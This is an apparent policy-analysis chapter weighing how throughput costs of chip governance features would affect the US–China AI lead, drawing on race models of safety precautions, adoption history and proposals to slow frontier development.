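The formula assumes that G stays constant, but G would rise if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, because better models would speed up the research that produces their successors. There are early signs of this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed a very demanding piece of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

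In such a feedback loop, a small loss of computing could keep adding to the delay. In the simplest case, the number of chips is fixed and the speed of research is proportional to the computing available. A developer with 13% less computing then does 13% less research every month, so each stage takes 1 ÷ 0.87 times as long. Work that would have taken 12 months takes 13.8, a delay of about 55 days. After a second year's worth of work, the delay is about 110 days.

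Each day of delay would also matter more if effective compute grew faster. When it grows 50-fold a year, a developer ten days ahead has 11% more effective compute than its rival. If it grew 100,000-fold, the same developer would have 37% more. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a roughly 15% chance that software would improve that much in a year once AI does the research.

The loop can keep accelerating progress only if doubling all the research done so far at least doubles the efficiency of the software. Otherwise, progress slows. Some published estimates meet that threshold and others fall short. A shortage of computing for experiments could also hold the loop back, as could the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers and combining their results. A shortage of computing would make runaway progress less likely but would make each lost chip matter more,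 so the G = 5 column would then be the safer one to use.

The loop would also favour whoever was already ahead. Suppose an American developer enters it 93 days before a Chinese one with equally good software and the same amount of computing, and only the American loses throughput. The Chinese developer overtakes only if the process lasts long enough for the loss to add up to 93 days. That would take more than eight years with a 3% loss, about 20 months with 13%, and six and a half months with 32%. If the Chinese developer had only a tenth of the computing, as today's figures suggest, the American one would have to lose 90% of its throughput before the two moved at the same speed.

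## What would falling behind China mean?

People who warn that the United States could fall behind China seldom say in what. On 13 September President Trump told reporters that the country was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The same day, in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked which capabilities a lead would cover, how large it would have to be and how long it would have to last. The debate about chips mixes at least four kinds of lead, and a small burden on chips affects each of them differently.

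### Four kinds of lead

The laboratories that build the most advanced models tend to care most about who has the best model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies being first to develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to the belief that whichever country built AGI first would dominate for good. This kind of lead is measured in time, and a location check would shorten it by minutes, while the heaviest features would shorten it by weeks or months.

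A second kind of lead is in the computing available for running finished models. A country with more of it can serve more customers and put more AI agents on a problem. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in deploying AI as well as developing it, and the Washington think tank FDD (2025) wants export controls partly to give the United States time to deploy its models faster than China can. A feature's overhead reduces this lead by the same percentage. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 7.2 times as much AI computing as China, and a 3% loss on every American chip would reduce that to about 7.0. The loss would last as long as the feature was on, but China would still be far behind.

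Others think mainly about market share. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". (The stack is everything from chips and cloud services to models and applications.) Nvidia has likewise said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro warns against policies that speed up the creation of permanent alternatives to American products. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) replies that selling a country hardware does not make it loyal to American software.

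Who is ahead depends on the layer of the AI stack. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) finds that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications. It rates the two sides as equal in AI models, and puts China ahead in energy, critical raw materials and connected devices.

Slowing Nvidia's chips would have little effect on its market share. If a feature slowed them by 13% and the company cut prices by 13% to compensate, its gross margin would fall from about 75% to 71%. Foreign buyers' distrust is a bigger danger to sales, and it depends more on how they perceive a feature than on how much computing it uses.

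The last kind of lead is military. According to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that in military AI "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't fully pursue the goals people intend). American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites AI's growing role in military and cyber operations as the reason for limiting rivals' access to computing. Armed forces usually take years to buy a new system, test it and train people to use it, so delaying a model by a few weeks would rarely change when a weapon enters service.

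Cyberattacks are different, because a model can start looking for security flaws on the day it is ready. Amodei wrote in June that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at this, had proved that AI models were now tools of national strategic consequence. Suppose American software companies get such a model six and a half months before Chinese hackers have an equally good one, and use that time to repair their software. Six and a half months is about the current gap in cyber ability for open-weight models. A feature that reduced chip throughput by 13% would shorten that lead by 13 to 32 days, or 7–16%. Someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks has good reason to oppose a feature that slows chips that much.

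### A shorter lead and a lost one

The phrase "falling behind" suggests that China would end up ahead. Most of the losses in question would only make the American lead shorter.

To dominate, China would have to do more than erase the American lead. Suppose a country needs to be 60 days ahead to gain lasting power over its rival. Even on the short estimate of the American lead, China would have to make up 93 days to draw level and then gain another 60, or 153 in all. Of the losses considered so far, only a 50% cut in throughput would be enough, and only under the most cautious assumption about the pace of progress, which gives a loss of 157 days. The 50% cut came from a hypothetical bottleneck in a cluster's network.

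Falling behind might also be temporary. Law professors Arbel and Tokson note that the leading laboratories change places in the rankings from month to month without any gaining control of the market.

A shorter lead can still do harm if the United States needs a lead long enough to do something specific, such as repair software or test a model before release. People who raise this objection make a stronger case when they name that purpose than when they warn of defeat.

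### Could a few weeks be decisive?

The argument that every week of lead is valuable starts with AI that improves itself. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about this summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. If that continues, each week of lead will matter more than it does today.

The side in front would then need a way to turn its better AI into lasting power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes some analysts' fear that an AI far beyond human ability might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. The rival's nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone, and the country with the AI could dictate terms before the rival caught up.

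Each step is open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from such an AI. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks and would be hard to disrupt with a cyberattack. They also expect self-improvement to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, in which case a rival would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves.

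Arbel and Tokson's best argument is that a lead in AI is hard to keep because competitors can copy the methods behind it. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the method was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use for training. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that engineers learn by doing, which are harder to copy than a training method.

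Arbel and Tokson published this in May, before the acceleration that Amodei describes, and their doubts about self-improvement look weaker now. The argument about copying has held up better, since a Chinese open-weight model released in November matched an American score set only 64 days earlier. But a laboratory that kept its best model to itself would be harder to copy.

Nobody knows how long a lead would have to be to prove decisive, and we can use that uncertainty to estimate the harm from a small loss. Suppose every length from zero to 24 months is equally likely to be the threshold, and the present lead is somewhere in that range. Losing some days then matters only if the threshold happens to fall within the days lost:

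chance that the loss matters = days lost ÷ 730

The chance is 1.8% for a loss of 13 days and 4.4% for a loss of 32 days. Someone who thinks the future of the world depends on this lead could reasonably refuse a 4% chance of losing it. The chance is about three in a million for the three minutes lost to a location check. Even if someone put it ten times higher by assuming that the threshold was probably close to the present lead, it would still be negligible.

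This calculation also assumes that a decisive American lead would be good. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, warning that China might go to war if it saw such a lead coming, and that a monopoly on the most powerful AI could help an American dictator as easily as a foreign one.

### Adoption across the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. He sees AI as a *general-purpose technology* like electricity, which makes a country richer only as one industry after another learns to use it. In Senate testimony, Ding (2023) argued that a country's ability to spread new technologies can predict its long-term growth better than its ability to invent them, because the path from an invention to higher productivity is long and uncertain. In a later *South China Morning Post* interview, reproduced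 in *China vs. USA* (2026), he called the contest with China a "diffusion marathon" that will take decades.

Ding's evidence comes from earlier industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, then the most advanced science-based industry. But the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through its factories, and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan made better memory chips and consumer electronics than American companies, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because American businesses put computers to use more widely.

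On this view, a model that arrives 13 days late hardly matters. The price of using AI matters more, because it affects how quickly ordinary companies adopt it. A feature that cut throughput by 3% would make each answer about 3% more expensive to produce. The amount of computing a dollar buys is growing by about 49% a year, so better hardware would offset that increase in four weeks. Even a feature that cut throughput much more would delay adoption by only months, and Ding expects adoption to take decades.

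There is some disagreement about which country is ahead in adoption. Ding told The Wire China that the United States spreads important technologies better than China does. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% in China. China still had 2.6 times as many users because its population is much larger. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees with Ding that the contest is partly about who deploys AI most effectively, and expects small, cheap models to become more valuable as companies adapt them to particular jobs.

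Ding's history may be a poor guide if AI can do the work of adoption itself. Electricity spread slowly partly because companies had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers. An AI agent that can use a company's existing software needs much less preparation. And if AI systems take over AI research, the country that leads in AI could gain a great deal before the rest of its economy adopts it. Ding's argument is strongest if AI remains a tool that people have to learn to use.

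### Is China racing at all?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge and concluded that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a two-sided race to AGI. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that China's leaders want AI mainly for economic development, that most of their influential advisers doubt AGI is close, and that the real race to build it is between American companies.

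An article in Transformer, drawing on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives several pieces of evidence. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. A state-led attempt at AGI would need the country's computing to be gathered into one project, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to do that. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that China is running "a different kind of race".

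This evidence is a better guide to what the Chinese government says and spends than to what it might do next. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "in public". A country can also be close behind without trying to win, and a Chinese model that is three months behind can find the same security flaws three months later.

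If the race is between American companies rather than with China, a mandate would matter less than critics assume. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all use governed chips, so a feature that slowed every chip by the same percentage would not change their ranking. Under a rule for exported chips, a company with more of its computing abroad would lose more, but the difference would be tiny.

Rendall and colleagues warn that treating China as a rival in a race could also turn it into one, and Arbel and Tokson describe how each side's investment would look like a threat to the other. Chip features could worsen or ease this distrust. A location check whose stated purpose is to keep chips out of China looks like containment to Beijing, whereas a feature that both countries used could reassure them. Trust is already low. When American executives called for slower AI development in September, the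 Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), described the idea as a way to protect their market dominance.

### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why developers in a race might neglect safety. This model gives the objector a better reason than national prestige to care about the lead.

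Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

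Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. Its expected payoff would then be at most s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader can therefore add precautions until the second team is just short of wanting to gamble:

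s − Δ = s(1 − e)

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

So the leader always wins, and it can afford to be safer the further ahead it is.

Suppose that abandoning every precaution would let a team finish 180 days sooner, and that e = 1. A leader with a 90-day lead has Δ = 0.5, so it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If a chip feature delays the leader by 13 days, the chance rises to 57%, and if it delays the leader by 32 days, to 68%. A leader with a 240-day lead could take every precaution, even after a 32-day delay.

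These percentages rest on an invented figure of 180 days and on the model's assumption that a team without precautions always causes a disaster, so they aren't forecasts. But they illustrate how losing weeks could matter even if China never came close to winning. A location check matters very little, since losing three minutes would raise the risk by about 0.001 percentage points. Reducing hostility would help much more than protecting a few days of the lead. If e fell from 1 to 0.5, the leader with a 90-day lead could take every precaution.

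Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that a race is more dangerous when the teams know more about each other. The table shows the results of their formulas when teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions (μ = 2 in their notation).

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
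|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team has more reason to take risks if it knows it is weak or can see a rival just ahead than if it knows neither. When teams are hostile or differ little, more competitors increase the danger, although the model has exceptions when each team knows only its own capability.

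This result counts against some governance features. A mechanism that reported how much computing a rival had used in training would let competitors see how close the race was. The effect would probably be small, because companies already publish test results for their AI models, and a location check reveals nothing about capability. The mathematical model also leaves out the main purpose of such reports, which is to let teams make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to take fewer risks than they would under competition, but they don't model that option.

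### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

The leader in the model spends every day it can spare on precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, saw this as the purpose of a lead. He wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right, for instance by doing extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself. This is a serious argument for the objection. If the lead is time reserved for safety work, a feature that uses up a month of it leaves a month less for that work.

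The argument fails if the leader never uses its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether the most powerful systems would be properly aligned. Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment suggests that he would rather use the time to move even faster. A month of lead is worth less if nobody would have spent it on safety, though it may have other uses, such as repairing software.

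Competition between American companies can also keep the leader from using its lead over China to be more careful. In the version of the model where capabilities are public, only the gap between the first and second teams affects safety. If both are American, the leader could lose first place to the other by slowing down, even if China is far behind. A feature that slowed all the American companies equally would hardly change the gap between them, so by this reasoning it wouldn't make them less careful until a Chinese company was close enough to take second place.

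American companies could use their lead over China to slow down together, as Amodei proposed in September. He thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate without giving up the American lead, though some forms of coordination would need the government's help to be legal. Superville and Tang report that Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed that development should slow. When asked about it the next day, Trump talked about staying ahead of China.

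Even using the whole lead over China wouldn't give Amodei the time he wants. Estimates of the lead range from about three to eight months, between an eighth and two thirds of what he asks for. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) concludes that the United States probably can't do that without an agreement with China.

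Anthropic has committed to a small experiment of this kind, in which it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Lifland's forecasting model suggests that doing this throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A 60–90 day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. By contrast, postponing a large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

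These delays are about as long as those a heavy chip feature would cause, so one of the companies most worried about a Chinese lead is prepared to accept roughly the same delay as a 13% loss of throughput would cause. But a waiting period lets researchers test the new model before it influences its successor. Chips that run 13% slower don't give them that opportunity, so the feature needs some other benefit to justify the delay.

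### What could be worth a month

A feature that helped the United States and China trust each other could provide far more time for safety than it used up. Rendall and colleagues identify verification as a key obstacle to any agreement to limit the most advanced AI, and Amodei's proposal for global coordination also depends on verification.

Suppose that workload verification costs American developers 32 days of their lead, and that an agreement would slow both countries for a year. If a day of joint slowdown is worth as much as a day of lead, the feature is worthwhile if it raises the chance of such an agreement by more than:

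32 ÷ 365 ≈ 9 percentage points

If it shortened the American lead by 13 days, it would need to raise the chance by about 3.6 points. For someone who expects Washington to use only a quarter of its lead for safety, and who values the lead only for that purpose, the 9 points fall to about 2. If designers left the feature off until China accepted the same checks, American developers would lose even less on their own.

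The people most worried about China may not accept that a day of lead is worth the same as a day of joint slowdown. Amodei has said that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and someone who puts that danger above every other will value the day of lead more. If each day of lead were worth three of joint slowdown, the feature would have to raise the chance of an agreement by 26 percentage points, which is a large effect to expect from hardware when neither government has committed to a deal. At the same rate, a location check would have to add only about nine minutes of joint slowdown, on average, to make up for the three minutes of lead lost. It could help inspectors find out whether either side had moved chips to a secret data centre.
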